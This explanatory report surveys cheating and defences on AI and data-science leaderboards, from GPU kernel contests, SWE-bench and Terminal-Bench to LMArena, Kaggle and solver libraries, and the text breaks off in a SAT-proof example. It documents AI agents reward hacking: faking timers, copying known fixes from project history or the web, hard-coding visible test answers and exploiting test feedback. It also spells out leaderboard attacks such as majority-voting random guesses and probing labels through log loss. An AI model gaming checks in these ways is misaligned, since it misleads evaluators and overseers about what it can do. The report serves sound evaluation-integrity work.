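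An exploit can also avoid this alarm by staying above the limit. A false time of 55 microseconds, for example, would score 0.91. A March 2026 post-mortem on kernelboard (2026), the site that displays GPU MODE's rankings, describes a case with similarly modest gains. The scorer timed 15 jobs together and divided the total by 15. An agent's entry combined the jobs so that it incurred a fixed start-up time of about 19.5 microseconds once instead of 15 times. On one problem this reduced the reported time per job from 18.75 to 4.83 microseconds, an apparent speedup of 3.9 times. The entry switched the trick off on the problem where combining the jobs would have gained nothing.

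The chip really did the work in that case, so checking the answers alone would not have helped. The contest was meant to measure separate jobs, but its scorer allowed entrants to merge them. A proposed fix times each job separately and checks its answer before the next one starts.

Another GPU MODE contest asked for a standard matrix calculation called an eigendecomposition. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, an account by someone who worked on one of the entries, explains that the entry briefly led the ranking with 1.203 milliseconds by returning a cached result instead of doing the calculation during the timed interval. The fastest version without a cache took 29.932 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. After the cached entry was removed, the entrant's accepted result of 39.976 milliseconds ranked 27th.

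*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) gives the best figures on how many entries are invalid. KernelGuard adds three layers to GPU MODE's scorer: fixed rules written by experts, a check against physical limits, and a language model that looks for new exploits. When the model finds an exploit with high confidence, the team turns it into another fixed rule, which takes less compute to run and is easier to audit. In three AMD contests, exploits made up 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) before KernelGuard and 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards.

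These are shares of all submissions. The share was probably much higher among the fastest entries, because a false time goes straight to the top. Even the remaining 152 could have filled the first fifty places in each of the three contests. The evidence for the fall is also only a before-and-after comparison, and the counts can't include exploits that nobody recognised. Still, the contests received about 5,700 submissions a day, so there is no realistic alternative to automation.

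Automated checks also reject honest work. In *reward hacking false positives*, an entrant describes adding a standard setting that helps a chip hide delays in fetching data. The entry passed every correctness test and an AI reviewer classified it as legitimate, but an automated detector blocked it from the leaderboard. It scored about 423,000 elements per second, slightly below the entrant's baseline of about 430,000. A detector that checked for suspicious gains before checking for suspicious code would have had no grounds to reject it.

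A kernel can also fail without an exploit or an error message. Wafer, a company that evaluates AI-written kernels, describes one that overflowed the chip's shared memory and read whatever was stored there, which changed from run to run. The company's scorer now requires the outputs of repeated runs to match bit for bit. That catches this kind of failure but would also reject some legitimate kernels, because adding numbers in parallel can give slightly different rounding each time.

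### Answers in the project's history

SWE-bench tests whether agents can repair real bugs from open-source projects. Each bug already has a published repair, and the benchmark gives the agent a copy of the project from before the repair. In 2025 users noticed that these copies still contained later changes. Some agents searched the project's history, found the repair and copied it. One reasoned that later versions had already fixed the bug, so it needed to apply the same fix.

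The maintainers said they had wrongly believed their code for removing the later history was sufficient. They released corrected copies and said the problem had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models. They did not rescore published entries in their announcement. A critic pointed out that the maintainers had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs, so their estimate of "a tiny fraction" is a guess.

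A later audit suggests that the problem became much larger. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the coding-agent company Cursor, reports on 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. Cursor's auditing agent, which wasn't told which runs had passed, concluded that in 63% of the successful runs Claude had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Claude found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

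Cursor then removed the history and blocked the web, except for a list of sites for installing software, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved repairs had accounted for 63% of the original score, or about 55 points. The score fell by only 14 points, so the model apparently solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the repair.

The leak affected some models far more than others, and this can change a ranking. Cursor also compared 18 model configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, was ninth with open access, at 79.15%, and last in the restricted version, at 71.60%. Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting hardly changed, at 76.33% and 76.06%. (Cursor published a result that made its own product look bad, which adds to its credibility.)

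Ordinary task defects seem to distort a ranking less than leaks do, because a broken task tends to hold back every agent, while a leak helps only the agents that use it. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports faults such as unclear instructions or inadequate tests in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of 19 agents stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

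Fixing the official version of a benchmark doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. SWE-bench had removed the later history by the time of Cursor's report, but Cursor's copies were older. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Poolside, found that all four agent benchmarks Poolside used allowed this kind of cheating through project histories or web searches. Poolside repaired its copies, sent the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers and found no significant cheating in its own runs. A leaderboard should therefore record which version of the environment produced each score.

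Since 18 November 2025, two SWE-bench leaderboards have accepted only academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*. Entrants must also submit readable traces of the agent's reasoning. The traces should help, but AISI found that models' written reasoning often leaves out their rule-breaking, so the record of the commands an agent ran is better evidence.

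Terminal-Bench removed OB-1, an agent made by OpenBlock, from its leaderboard for storing encrypted solutions in its program, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. It also removed Pilot, whose makers had uploaded the test files with the agent. They called this an accident, and the maintainers invited them to resubmit. ForgeCode had sometimes downloaded solutions into its own instruction file, and the maintainers changed its score to zero on only those tasks. Terminal-Bench now requires a log for every passing run and has an agent check the logs. It also lets entrants challenge the findings, and it promised to publish the checking program so that entrants can check their own runs before submitting.

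That right to challenge matters because automated judges make mistakes. *DarwinX* (2026) reports an entrant's own audit of 370 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, which flagged two. In one, the agent had read an answer from a task's published documentation after its own research failed. The other flag was wrong because the agent had written a genuine solution.

### Different machines in one table

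Two scores can both be honest but not comparable, which was OpenBlock's first problem with Terminal-Bench. OpenBlock gave its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a five-minute limit. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, shortened it for three and left two unchanged. Terminal-Bench added a checklist for approving submissions and replaced the score with a footnote until OpenBlock reran the entry.

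MLE-bench, OpenAI's benchmark of past Kaggle contests, ranks agents by the percentage of contests in which their entry would have earned a medal. It put all entries in a single table, although they had between 12 and 36 hours and ran on hardware ranging from one NVIDIA V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, to two H100s.

One entry in the table ran on two H100s for 24 hours, and another ran on one V100 for 12. By the manufacturer's peak figures, two H100s are about 16 times as fast as one V100, so the first entry had about 32 times as much computation available. A critic who reviewed the table in March 2026 put the largest gap in computing power at about seven times, but that figure compares two H100s with one A100, which is faster than a V100. The H100 entry earned medals in 62.67% of contests and the V100 entry in 35.11%. The two entries also used different language models, so nobody can tell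 from the table how much of the difference was due to the agent's design.

Hardware alone didn't determine the scores. An entry with a single A100 scored 63.11%, slightly ahead of the one with two H100s, and the entry with 36 hours scored only 34.22%.

The maintainers moved two entries, Disarray and LoongFlow, to a separate table of "Additional Submissions" because of a different problem, the use of test scores during a run. LoongFlow's search had used the test score to choose which programs to develop further, and Disarray's team had reported using test feedback.

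The critic objected that entries left in the main table had done the same. The published code for Famou-Agent, then first in that table, graded candidate programs on the test data and used the results to guide its search, although its team had said that the agent used only a separate validation set. Another entry, KAPSO, stopped as soon as the test data showed that it had earned a medal, and its paper openly described this. This is a form of optional stopping, which favours lucky runs.

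Only 15 of the 28 entries in the main table had a complete program available, while eight had parts of one and five had none. The maintainers treated entries that nobody could check as compliant, so a team that admitted using test feedback did worse than one that did not disclose it. The critic proposed returning to a single table with added columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test feedback.

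Listing hardware and running time in leaderboard columns works well because readers can take them into account. Columns work less well for test feedback, because a score that has guided the search no longer measures performance on unseen data. The maintainers were right to separate entries that used test feedback, but they should have marked the entries they couldn't check as unverified instead of assuming that they complied.

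Kernel research has the same difficulty, and it has no shared table of results. *CompoundingKernel* (November 2026) compared kernel-writing systems whose developers had tested them on different chips (A100, H100, H20 and B200) and used different safeguards against exploits. The speedups reported for two such systems are therefore little evidence of which is better. SWE-bench has a smaller version of this problem, because the standard agent program it uses to compare models changes over time, and it records those changes with version numbers.

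### Choosing which result to publish

An entrant can also mislead without tampering with the scorer, by testing many versions and publishing the best. LMArena ranks chatbots by public votes, in which a user sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on LMArena for Maverick, one of its new Llama 4 models. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released for download.

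LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not met the site's expectations of model providers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, and it updated its policies. It also added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the release. They argued that private testing favours large companies, which can try many versions and withdraw the weak ones. They also found that a few companies received a large share of the votes and other user data, which can help them tune a model to voters' taste. They recommended limiting the number of private versions and publishing all their scores.

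If 27 equally good versions have ratings with a standard error of 6 points, the highest-rated one will look about 12 points better than it is. On the usual rating scale, a 12-point lead means winning 51.7% of comparisons instead of 50%. That could reorder close rivals but couldn't explain a fall from second to 32nd, so most of that fall must have come from real differences between the two versions.

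LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures and replied that any provider could submit more versions. It also said that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public couldn't test them. It continued to allow private testing, but agreed to revise how it chooses which models to show users.

The first argument is weak, because an equal right to test 27 versions does little for a laboratory that can afford to test only one. The second is reasonable for individual scores, but LMArena could still publish how many versions each provider tried. If it counted only votes cast after release, providers would no longer gain from picking a version that scored well by luck, just as fresh seeds remove that advantage in a training contest. This wouldn't help if the provider had tuned the model to please voters, or if the public received a different model.

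### What each defence catches

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser-run scoring | Invented results, changed time limits, unequal hardware | Exploits in the submitted code |
| Isolated processes | Tampering with the clock, scoring code or reference answers | Answers found on the web or stored in the entry |
| Randomised inputs | Memorised and cached answers | A false clock, or less work charged than done |
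| Hidden tests | Code written only to pass known tests | Tests that are too weak or have leaked |
| Published logs | Looked-up answers, use of test scores | Anything done outside the logged run |
| Outside reproduction | Invented results and faults in the entrant's own set-up | Exploits that also work on the second scorer |

Organisers get the most protection from running the scoring themselves, in a process the entry can't reach. Prime Intellect's frozen verifier for training runs follows the same principle. Epoch AI uses a simple version for agents. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it runs every model itself, under the same limits and without network access. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) keeps the timer and the accuracy test in separate processes, and tests each kernel inside the larger software that would normally use it. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips,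 gives credit for speed only if the scorer detects the submitted kernel running on the chip. Its specification includes the protections, so entrants know about them before they start.

Hidden tests catch only the faults they cover. When researchers wrote additional tests for SWE-bench, they found 345 faulty repairs that had passed the original tests. Correcting these scoring errors changed 24.4% of the entries on its Verified leaderboard and produced 11 changes in rank. Hidden tests can also leak. In Cursor's audit, one agent found a web page that displayed them. Kaggle's hidden data is safer because the entrant's agent never needs to download it.

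When logs are published, someone has to decide what counts as an attempt to cheat. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an action only if the commands show its purpose. It doesn't rely on the agent's stated reasoning, because some models reveal much more of it than others. Language models read every run, and a person checks each finding that counts. The benchmark publishes all of these findings, along with 11 borderline cases it didn't count, so readers who would use a different standard can recalculate the total.

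Reproducing a score with the same scoring program won't expose an exploit. Outsiders caught Sakana's error because they examined the code and made their own measurements. The Princeton leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini* marks results that its team has reproduced. The mark is good evidence that the entrant didn't invent the score, but it doesn't rule out a leak in the benchmark.

Stricter scoring also excludes some honest ideas. *SOL-ExecBench* forbids running several streams of work at once because agents used them to hide work from the timer, although some fast kernels use them legitimately. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) built a version of the NanoGPT speedrun for agents. It replaces each entry's loss function with its own at run time. That should prevent most of the invalid scores seen in Parameter Golf, but entrants can no longer improve the loss function.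 The researchers accepted this restriction, and their best agent-written program still took 172.68 seconds, against 175.2 for the record at the time.

Organisers can find many of the flaws in a scorer before entrants do. Zhong and colleagues had one agent attack a scorer, a second repair it and a third confirm that honest solutions still passed. The attacker could read the scoring code, which helped. On one kernel problem, attackers with the code twice found an exploit that 49 attempts without it had missed. When the researchers replaced the third agent with a single reference solution to save money, the repairs also blocked a legitimate way of loading kernels, and nothing in the process detected the mistake.

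In the researchers' tests, repairing KernelBench's scorer cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to zero. The repaired scorer also withstood new attacks by stronger models than the one that repaired it. In Terminal-Bench, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment shared one scoring program, so a repair found on one task protected the rest, while most of Terminal-Bench's tests are specific to a single task. Organisers who expect many agents should therefore put as much of the scoring as they can into one shared program.

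## How does Kaggle protect its rankings, and where do agents strain them?

Every score a competition reports reveals a little about the hidden answers, even if no entrant can tamper with the scorer. Kaggle, which Google owns, designed many of its rules to address this problem. *Position* (2025), a paper by Kaggle staff, treats leaked and previously seen test data as the most pressing concerns in evaluating generative AI. It argues that competitions help because they keep supplying new tasks.

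In a typical contest, entrants download labelled training data and predict the labels of a test set. Kaggle divides the test set into two parts. The public leaderboard ranks entrants on one part while the contest runs, and the private leaderboard ranks them on the other after it closes. A team can usually make about five submissions a day. Before the deadline, it selects the entries, usually two, that will count toward its final ranking.

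The limit on final entries reduces the luck that comes from picking the best of many scores, which also inflates results in training speedruns. When submissions are equally good and their errors are independent, the better of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the best of 400 is almost three standard deviations too high.

In a code competition, entrants submit a program instead of a file of predictions. Kaggle runs the program on its own machines, normally with a time limit and no internet access. For that run, it replaces a small visible sample of test data with the hidden test set. Each person may have only one account, and teams may not share code privately with other teams. Winners must hand over the code and documentation needed to reproduce the winning entry.

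Replacing the visible test data with hidden data works well against coding agents' habit of hard-coding answers. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes a 2026 contest on the geology of oil wells, in which agents wrote essentially all of his code. Claude repeatedly tried to write the answers for the three visible test wells into the program. Such a program would have failed on the real test, because Kaggle would swap those wells for hidden ones. His team finished 93rd of more than 6,000 without relying on hard-coded answers.

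### How scores give away the answers

An entrant can raise a public score without learning anything about the problem. Suppose the public leaderboard uses *n* = 4,000 yes-or-no labels, and the entrant submits *k* = 400 sets of random guesses. Their scores average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points.

The entrant then reverses every answer in each set that scored below half, so a set that scored 49.2% becomes one that would score 50.8%. After this step, the 400 sets are right 50.63% of the time on average. Finally, the entrant takes a majority vote of the 400 sets on each label. About 202.5 of the 400 votes will be correct on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is therefore right with a probability of about Φ(0.25), or 60%, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For other numbers of guesses and labels, the expected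 public score is approximately

Φ(√(2*k* / (π*n*))).

The private score stays at 50% because none of the feedback was about the private labels. This is the main reason for having two leaderboards. The daily limit of five submissions also slows the attack. At that rate, 400 submissions take 80 days, and 47 submissions would bring the public score to only about 53%.

An honest entrant can do a milder version of the same thing without noticing. Anyone who keeps each change that raises the public score and drops each one that lowers it gradually fits the entry to the public labels. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. It seems to have done little damage before agents. In a 2019 paper, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

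Some metrics reveal the test labels much faster than accuracy does. Log loss penalises each prediction according to the probability it gave to the correct label. An entrant can choose probabilities so that a label of "yes" instead of "no" changes the total by one unit for the first label, two for the second and four for the third. The total then identifies all three labels. In 2017 Jacob Whitehill used this method in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening. He reached a loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848 without training a model for the task. The final ranking used a second test set, so this would not have won him the contest.

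### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's 2015 paper *The Ladder* proposed a leaderboard that reveals less about the hidden test data. The leaderboard reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step η, only if that score beats the entrant's best reported score by at least η. Otherwise, it repeats the best reported score.

With a step of one percentage point, the random-guess attack gives the attacker almost no information, because most of the 400 sets produce no new score. An attacker could instead make random changes to the best set so far and wait for an improvement. That would probably gain two or three percentage points in 400 submissions, compared with ten on an ordinary leaderboard.

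The algorithm's guarantee depends on how seldom the reported score can change. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and each improvement is at least η, there can be at most about 1/η improvements, however many submissions arrive. An entrant who adapts to the feedback can therefore follow only a limited number of different paths, and the test set needs to be reliable only for the submissions on those paths. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the reported best score stays within a constant multiple of

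(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

of the true best score with high probability. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so even a hundredfold increase in *k* weakens the guarantee only slightly.

The guarantee is rather weak for test sets of ordinary size. For 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, the theorem allows an error of about 21 percentage points at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would require about 44 million labels. The Ladder does much better than this bound against the attacks above, but an organiser can't cite the theorem as proof that a contest's public scores are accurate.

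The Ladder also withholds useful feedback. Leading Kaggle teams are often separated by less than a tenth of a point, so a one-point step would hide all of their real improvements. Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the step from the data by testing whether each improvement is statistically significant. But ranking entrants requires a separate ladder for each one, and the first submission from any account still gets a score, so someone with 400 accounts can still carry out much of the original attack.

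### Two rulings from before agents

Using two leaderboards and a sealed machine doesn't help if the entrant already has the answers. In 2019 a team called Bestpetting won the $10,000 first prize in a Kaggle code competition for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian adoption site that wanted to predict how quickly people would adopt each pet. Benjamin Minixhofer, another contestant, found the fraud months later while helping the site deploy the winning program.

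The team had obtained the adoption speeds of pets in the private test set and hidden them in an outside data file that appeared to be about pet pictures. Its program turned each test pet's details into a code, looked for that code in the file and retrieved the pet's adoption speed. It did this for only about one pet in ten, presumably because a perfect score would have looked suspicious. Kaggle ran the program on its own machines without internet access, but the team could still use the hidden answers because Kaggle allowed outside data files.

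Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020 for fraudulently obtaining and obscuring test data, according to a Vice report excerpted in Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*. One member, a leading Kaggle competitor, apologised publicly, said he had wanted ranking points rather than money, and promised to return his share of the prize. The concealment showed intent, which made this an easy case of fraud. But Kaggle had awarded the prize based on code that contained the evidence, and only an outsider with a practical reason to understand the program found it.

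The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook and its partners ran on Kaggle, led to a much more debatable ruling. Entrants had to tell real videos from ones in which software had altered a person's face or voice. The team All Faces Are Real had the best private score, and first place was worth $500,000. In June 2020 the organisers disqualified its entry because of the outside images and videos the team had used for training.

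The team said in a public statement that it had used material licensed for commercial use and believed this satisfied the contest's rule on outside data. The organisers accepted that point but applied a separate rule about the documentation that winners submit, which required permission from every person who appeared in the material. The team could not ask for permission because it could not identify those people.

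Facebook had good reason to care about the rights of people whose faces end up in a training set, especially for a tool it might use. But the team could fairly complain about how it learned of the requirement, because an entrant who reads the rule on outside data would not expect a stricter one in a section on winners' paperwork. The organisers could have ruled on each data source before the deadline, when a team could still have trained without it. The disqualification was defensible as a decision about which entry Facebook could safely use, but it left the entrant to bear all the consequences of unclear rules.

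### What agents achieved in 2026

In March 2026, a person working with three language models won a contest in Kaggle's Playground series, which is mainly for practice. Entrants predicted which customers would leave a telephone company. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes how GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winner chose the overall method, supplied some of the ideas and asked the models for others.

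The winner scored experiments by cross-validation, which can be done without Kaggle. The program divides the training data into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and predicts the part it left out. It repeats this for every part, so each training example gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The agents saved these predictions for all their models and used them to learn how best to combine the models. The final entry combined 150 of the 850 models in four layers.

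If the usual limit of five submissions a day applied, Kaggle could have scored fewer than one in five of these experiments. The limit would therefore have restricted how much the winner could learn about the hidden labels, but hardly restricted the search. Choosing from 850 models will have made the cross-validation scores somewhat too good, but first place is still solid evidence of a good entry, because Kaggle ranked it on hidden labels.

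A longer campaign took place outside Kaggle, in the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest with the same basic structure run by the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Entrants predict how human cells respond when researchers suppress each of 300 genes. In September and October 2026, an agent system worked on this for 34 days while one researcher steered it. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,550 local experiments and 47 official submissions to the validation leaderboard, which accepted two a day. The campaign cost about $7,703, including $3,663 for language models.

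The agents built a substitute for the official scorer from public code and data, and used it to choose what to submit. The first version's scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the official ones, and it overstated the official score three times. One early entry gained six times as much on the substitute as on the official scorer. The agents revised the substitute whenever its scores diverged from the official ones, and later versions reached a correlation of up to 0.88.

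The researcher contributed mainly by interpreting results. One of the six parts of the official score had stayed at zero in every entry, because it gave credit only when an error fell below a fixed threshold. The researcher noticed this, and the system began tracking the error itself so the agents could see progress before it earned any credit. The next record raised the score by 0.0448, the largest gain of the campaign.

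The final entry scored 0.2342 on the validation data and 0.2199 on the final test, which used cells of different types and scored each team only once. Its position went from 123rd of 1,458 teams to 102nd of 807:

| | Validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Score (higher is better) | 0.2342 | 0.2199 |
| Rank | 123rd of 1,458 | 102nd of 807 |
| Position from the top | 8.4% | 12.6% |

The entry looks worse on the final test by percentage but better by rank. These results are hard to compare mainly because the two tables contain different teams. If the 651 teams missing from the final table had all ranked below this entry, and nothing else had changed, it would have come 123rd of 807, or 15.2% from the top. The entry did better than that, although some stronger teams may also have dropped out. A fair comparison would rank the same 807 teams on both sets of data.

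The 6% fall in the score is equally hard to interpret, since the new cells may have been harder to predict. But severe overfitting would have made the score collapse, and there is no sign of that. This fits with how little official feedback the agents received, which was 47 scores in 34 days.

### NeuroGolf and the value of sharing

Entrants in NeuroGolf 2026, another Kaggle contest, had to build 400 very small neural networks. Each network had to solve one puzzle from ARC-AGI, a collection in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Networks with fewer parameters and lower memory use scored better, and all 400 had to finish within 30 minutes. The software company Godel, which employs a member of the third-placed team, says the team used ChatGPT and Codex to solve the puzzles and shrink the networks in separate sessions.

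About 3,000 teams took part, and Kaggle disqualified around 100 of them after checking the results. Godel doesn't say why, so the disqualifications aren't evidence of 100 scoring exploits. Kaggle also removes teams for using duplicate accounts or sharing code privately, which would have been especially profitable here.

Because the 400 puzzles are separate problems, two teams that merge can keep the smaller correct network for each one. Their combined entry is then at least as good as either team's on every puzzle, as long as it meets the time limit. Godel's data scientist had been ranked between 9th and 15th on her own before she joined a team of four, and combining their solutions improved the overall score. Kaggle allows open mergers like this one. Two teams that secretly exchanged networks would get the same benefit, and an adjudicator who checked only the networks would find nothing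 wrong.

One person can run a hundred agents on the same account and let them share everything they find without breaking Kaggle's rules. A hundred people would have to form twenty teams of five, with no private sharing between teams. Kaggle's limits on team size and private sharing were a reasonable way to cap the labour behind one entry, but they apply only to people.

### A prize without a metric

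Kaggle can't use hidden test data to rank entries in a contest that has no test. In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened a hackathon for new ways to measure AI systems' cognitive abilities, such as attention and learning. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 each for the two best entries in each of five tracks and $25,000 each for the four best overall. The organisers had to judge the quality of each benchmark because no number could rank the entries.

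After the results came out, a participant complained in the contest's forum that one of the $25,000 winning entries was full of inconsistencies and looked like unchecked AI output. The complaint spread widely in July. The entry was linked to *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and Illueca-Fernandez, 2026), a paper by researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute. Their benchmark tests metacognition, a system's awareness of its own possible errors, by checking whether models change their answers for good reasons or only because of social pressure.

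Much of the reaction was about style. Some readers thought the paper's subtitle, "Scale Buys Evaluation but Not Control in AI Metacognition", sounded like Claude, which is weak evidence of who wrote the paper and no evidence about its measurements. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* repeated the charge without naming the entry or testing its results. Others in the forum defended the decision, arguing that the winning entries were useful despite some mistakes. That is also a poor argument, because a mistake in a benchmark can change what it measures.

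Google and Kaggle do not seem to have published a point-by-point answer. A short account of how the judges scored the entry and which alleged errors they checked would have helped both the critic and the winners. Without one, people guessed that an AI had done the judging, though they had no evidence for it.

An adjudicator could have partly checked the entry by rerunning five of the 35 models in a day and comparing the scores. In *Behavioral Metacognition Under Social Pressure*, Abtahi and colleagues explain how anyone can install and run the benchmark. Testing one model takes 520 model calls and about an hour on a fast service. Repeated runs would also have shown how much of the ranking was noise, since the best and worst models were only 12.6 points apart and neighbouring models differed by less than 0.4 points on average. These checks would have separated invented or careless figures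 from real ones, though they wouldn't have established that the benchmark measures metacognition.

Judges also have to decide how to treat entrants who admit their work's weaknesses. zxsimon won one of the $10,000 prizes with a set of simple strategy games for language models. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, he writes that a good evaluation should either closely match real use or give stable results when the prompts change, and admits that his games do neither. A language model can easily fill an entry with confident claims, so judges who reward confidence will put candid entrants like zxsimon at a disadvantage.

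### One person with hundreds of agents

Kaggle appears to have no general ban on autonomous agents in its ordinary contests. Its standard rules require the entrant to be an adult with an account, so an agent can't enter in its own name. They also allow automated machine-learning tools if the entrant has the licences needed to meet the winner's obligations. That provision was written when such tools mostly chose and tuned models, but its wording doesn't exclude an agent that also does the rest of the work. Individual contests can set stricter rules.

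The standard rules limit spending only loosely. Outside tools and data must be reasonably accessible to everyone and cost little. For example, the rules allow a small subscription to a language model but not a data licence that costs more than the prize. The $3,663 that Wang and colleagues spent on models falls between these examples. An entrant who runs hundreds of agents can't tell from them whether the bill is acceptable, and Kaggle would have trouble verifying it.

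Kaggle is also developing separate contests for AI systems. A 2026 talk, summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, covered exams and a leaderboard for agents. Meg Risdal of Kaggle has called for "competitions, but for models and agents", as quoted in Ishihara's (2026) slide deck on Kaggle's future, *Agent 時代の Kaggle 展望*. But these additions don't settle what agents may do in the contests that people enter.

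The daily submission limit still works if all the agents share one account. They can run as many local experiments as they like, but they get no more official scores than one person would. The limit fails if the operator opens more accounts. A hundred accounts would allow 500 submissions a day, enough to complete the random-guess attack in an afternoon. They would also allow 200 final entries instead of two, and the best of 200 equally good entries looks about 2.75 standard deviations better than it is. That gain would carry over to the private leaderboard, because the operator needs only one account to win.

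Kaggle prohibits duplicate accounts, but people created them long before agents existed. These accounts used to be easier to recognise because one person's accounts tended to submit similar code or predictions. Agents can easily write a different program for each account, so Kaggle would have to rely more on checking identities, at least for anyone in line for a prize.

Agents also make outside data harder to police. In the virtual cell campaign, the agents found and added six public data sets. The rules allowed this, and the organisers had never published the answers for the test cells. Lukyanenko reports that his agents introduced leaks and silently changed data sets. In a contest like PetFinder's, an agent free to add outside data could collect a data set that contained test answers, and the operator might submit the entry without knowing. An adjudicator would then find the same kind of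 answer file as in the PetFinder case, but no proof that any person had meant to cheat. The adjudicator should remove the score with or without such proof.

The winner's duty to hand over code was already a weak defence against hidden answers, and agents make it weaker. If the 150 models in the Playground winner's final entry took a proportionate share of the 600,000 lines, they would account for roughly 106,000. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need more than five weeks of full-time work to read them all. Kaggle can rerun such an entry much more easily than it can read it, but a rerun would have reproduced Bestpetting's score.

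A test on data from after the deadline, as in forecasting contests, would have exposed that team, because it could not have hidden answers that did not exist yet. Ishihara expects simulation contests, in which submitted programs typically play games against each other, to become a standard format on Kaggle. These contests have no answer key to leak, but an operator with a hundred accounts could still enter a hundred programs and have the rest lose on purpose to one favourite.

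## How do solver libraries and tables of mathematical records check a claimed best result?

A solver library lists fixed problems, called instances, whose data anyone can download. A record claim is an answer to one of them that is better than the current record. The library can publish everything, including its records, because a copy of a record doesn't beat it. Kaggle, by contrast, has to hide its answers because entrants who could see them could submit them.

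MIPLIB is a library of integer programs, which are problems of finding the best values for variables that must satisfy linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Airlines solve such problems to assign crews to flights. MIPLIB dates from 1992, and its sixth edition is a joint project of research institutes and companies that sell competing solvers. Contributors email solutions to the maintainers, who publish numbered updates to a list of best known values. Version 36 came out in January 2026.

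CVRPLib covers vehicle routing, where the goal is to find the shortest total distance for trucks of limited capacity to serve every customer from a depot. Researchers at Brazilian and Canadian universities organise its contests. QAPLIB covers assignment problems, such as placing the departments of a hospital so that people walk as little as possible between them. Rainer Burkard, Stefan Karisch and Franz Rendl started it in 1991. QAPLIB lists a lower bound beside each best known cost, so readers can see how much lower the cost might go.

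Individual mathematicians maintain similar tables. Eckard Specht and Erich Friedman keep lists of packings, which are arrangements of shapes inside a container. Henry Cohn keeps a table of kissing numbers, which are how many equal spheres can touch a central one in each dimension. Alexandre Sedoglavic catalogues schemes for computing matrix products with few multiplications.

### A better solution and a best solution

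Suppose a hospital has 30 departments and 30 places to put them. A program can check the total travel for one arrangement by adding up 900 products of traffic and distance. To show that no arrangement has a lower total, somebody has to rule out all of the roughly 2.7 × 10³² others.

According to CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026), anyone can submit an improved solution, which enters the library after a check, but a claim of optimality needs a citable reference for the method. In June 2025, for example, CVRPLib accepted Zhengzhong You and Yu Yang's proofs of optimality for three instances. They had used a solver called RouteOpt. A reference lets other researchers examine the method, but they still have to trust that the program had no bugs and ran to the end.

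MIPLIB labels an instance "open" until somebody reports either finding a best solution and showing that it is best, or showing that no solution exists. These reports can be wrong. The library had tagged the instance supportcase22 as infeasible, meaning that no solution existed, but in July 2023 it announced that the instance had one (MIPLIB, 2023). A single solution refutes a claim of infeasibility, but a false claim can stand for years if nobody finds one.

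A best known solution can be a valid record and still be far from the true minimum. In MIPLIB (2024), the best known cost of an instance called kosova1 falls from 293 to 6, although the earlier solution was also valid.

### Proofs that no solution exists

The SAT Competition has gone furthest in closing this gap. Solving a SAT problem means deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. If the solver answers "satisfiable", it prints the assignment of values it found, and a short program checks it. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", it has to print a proof that no such assignment exists.

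Take two variables, *a* and *b*, and four conditions:

1. *a* or *b*
2. *a* or not *b*
3. not *a* or *b*
4. not *a* or not *b*

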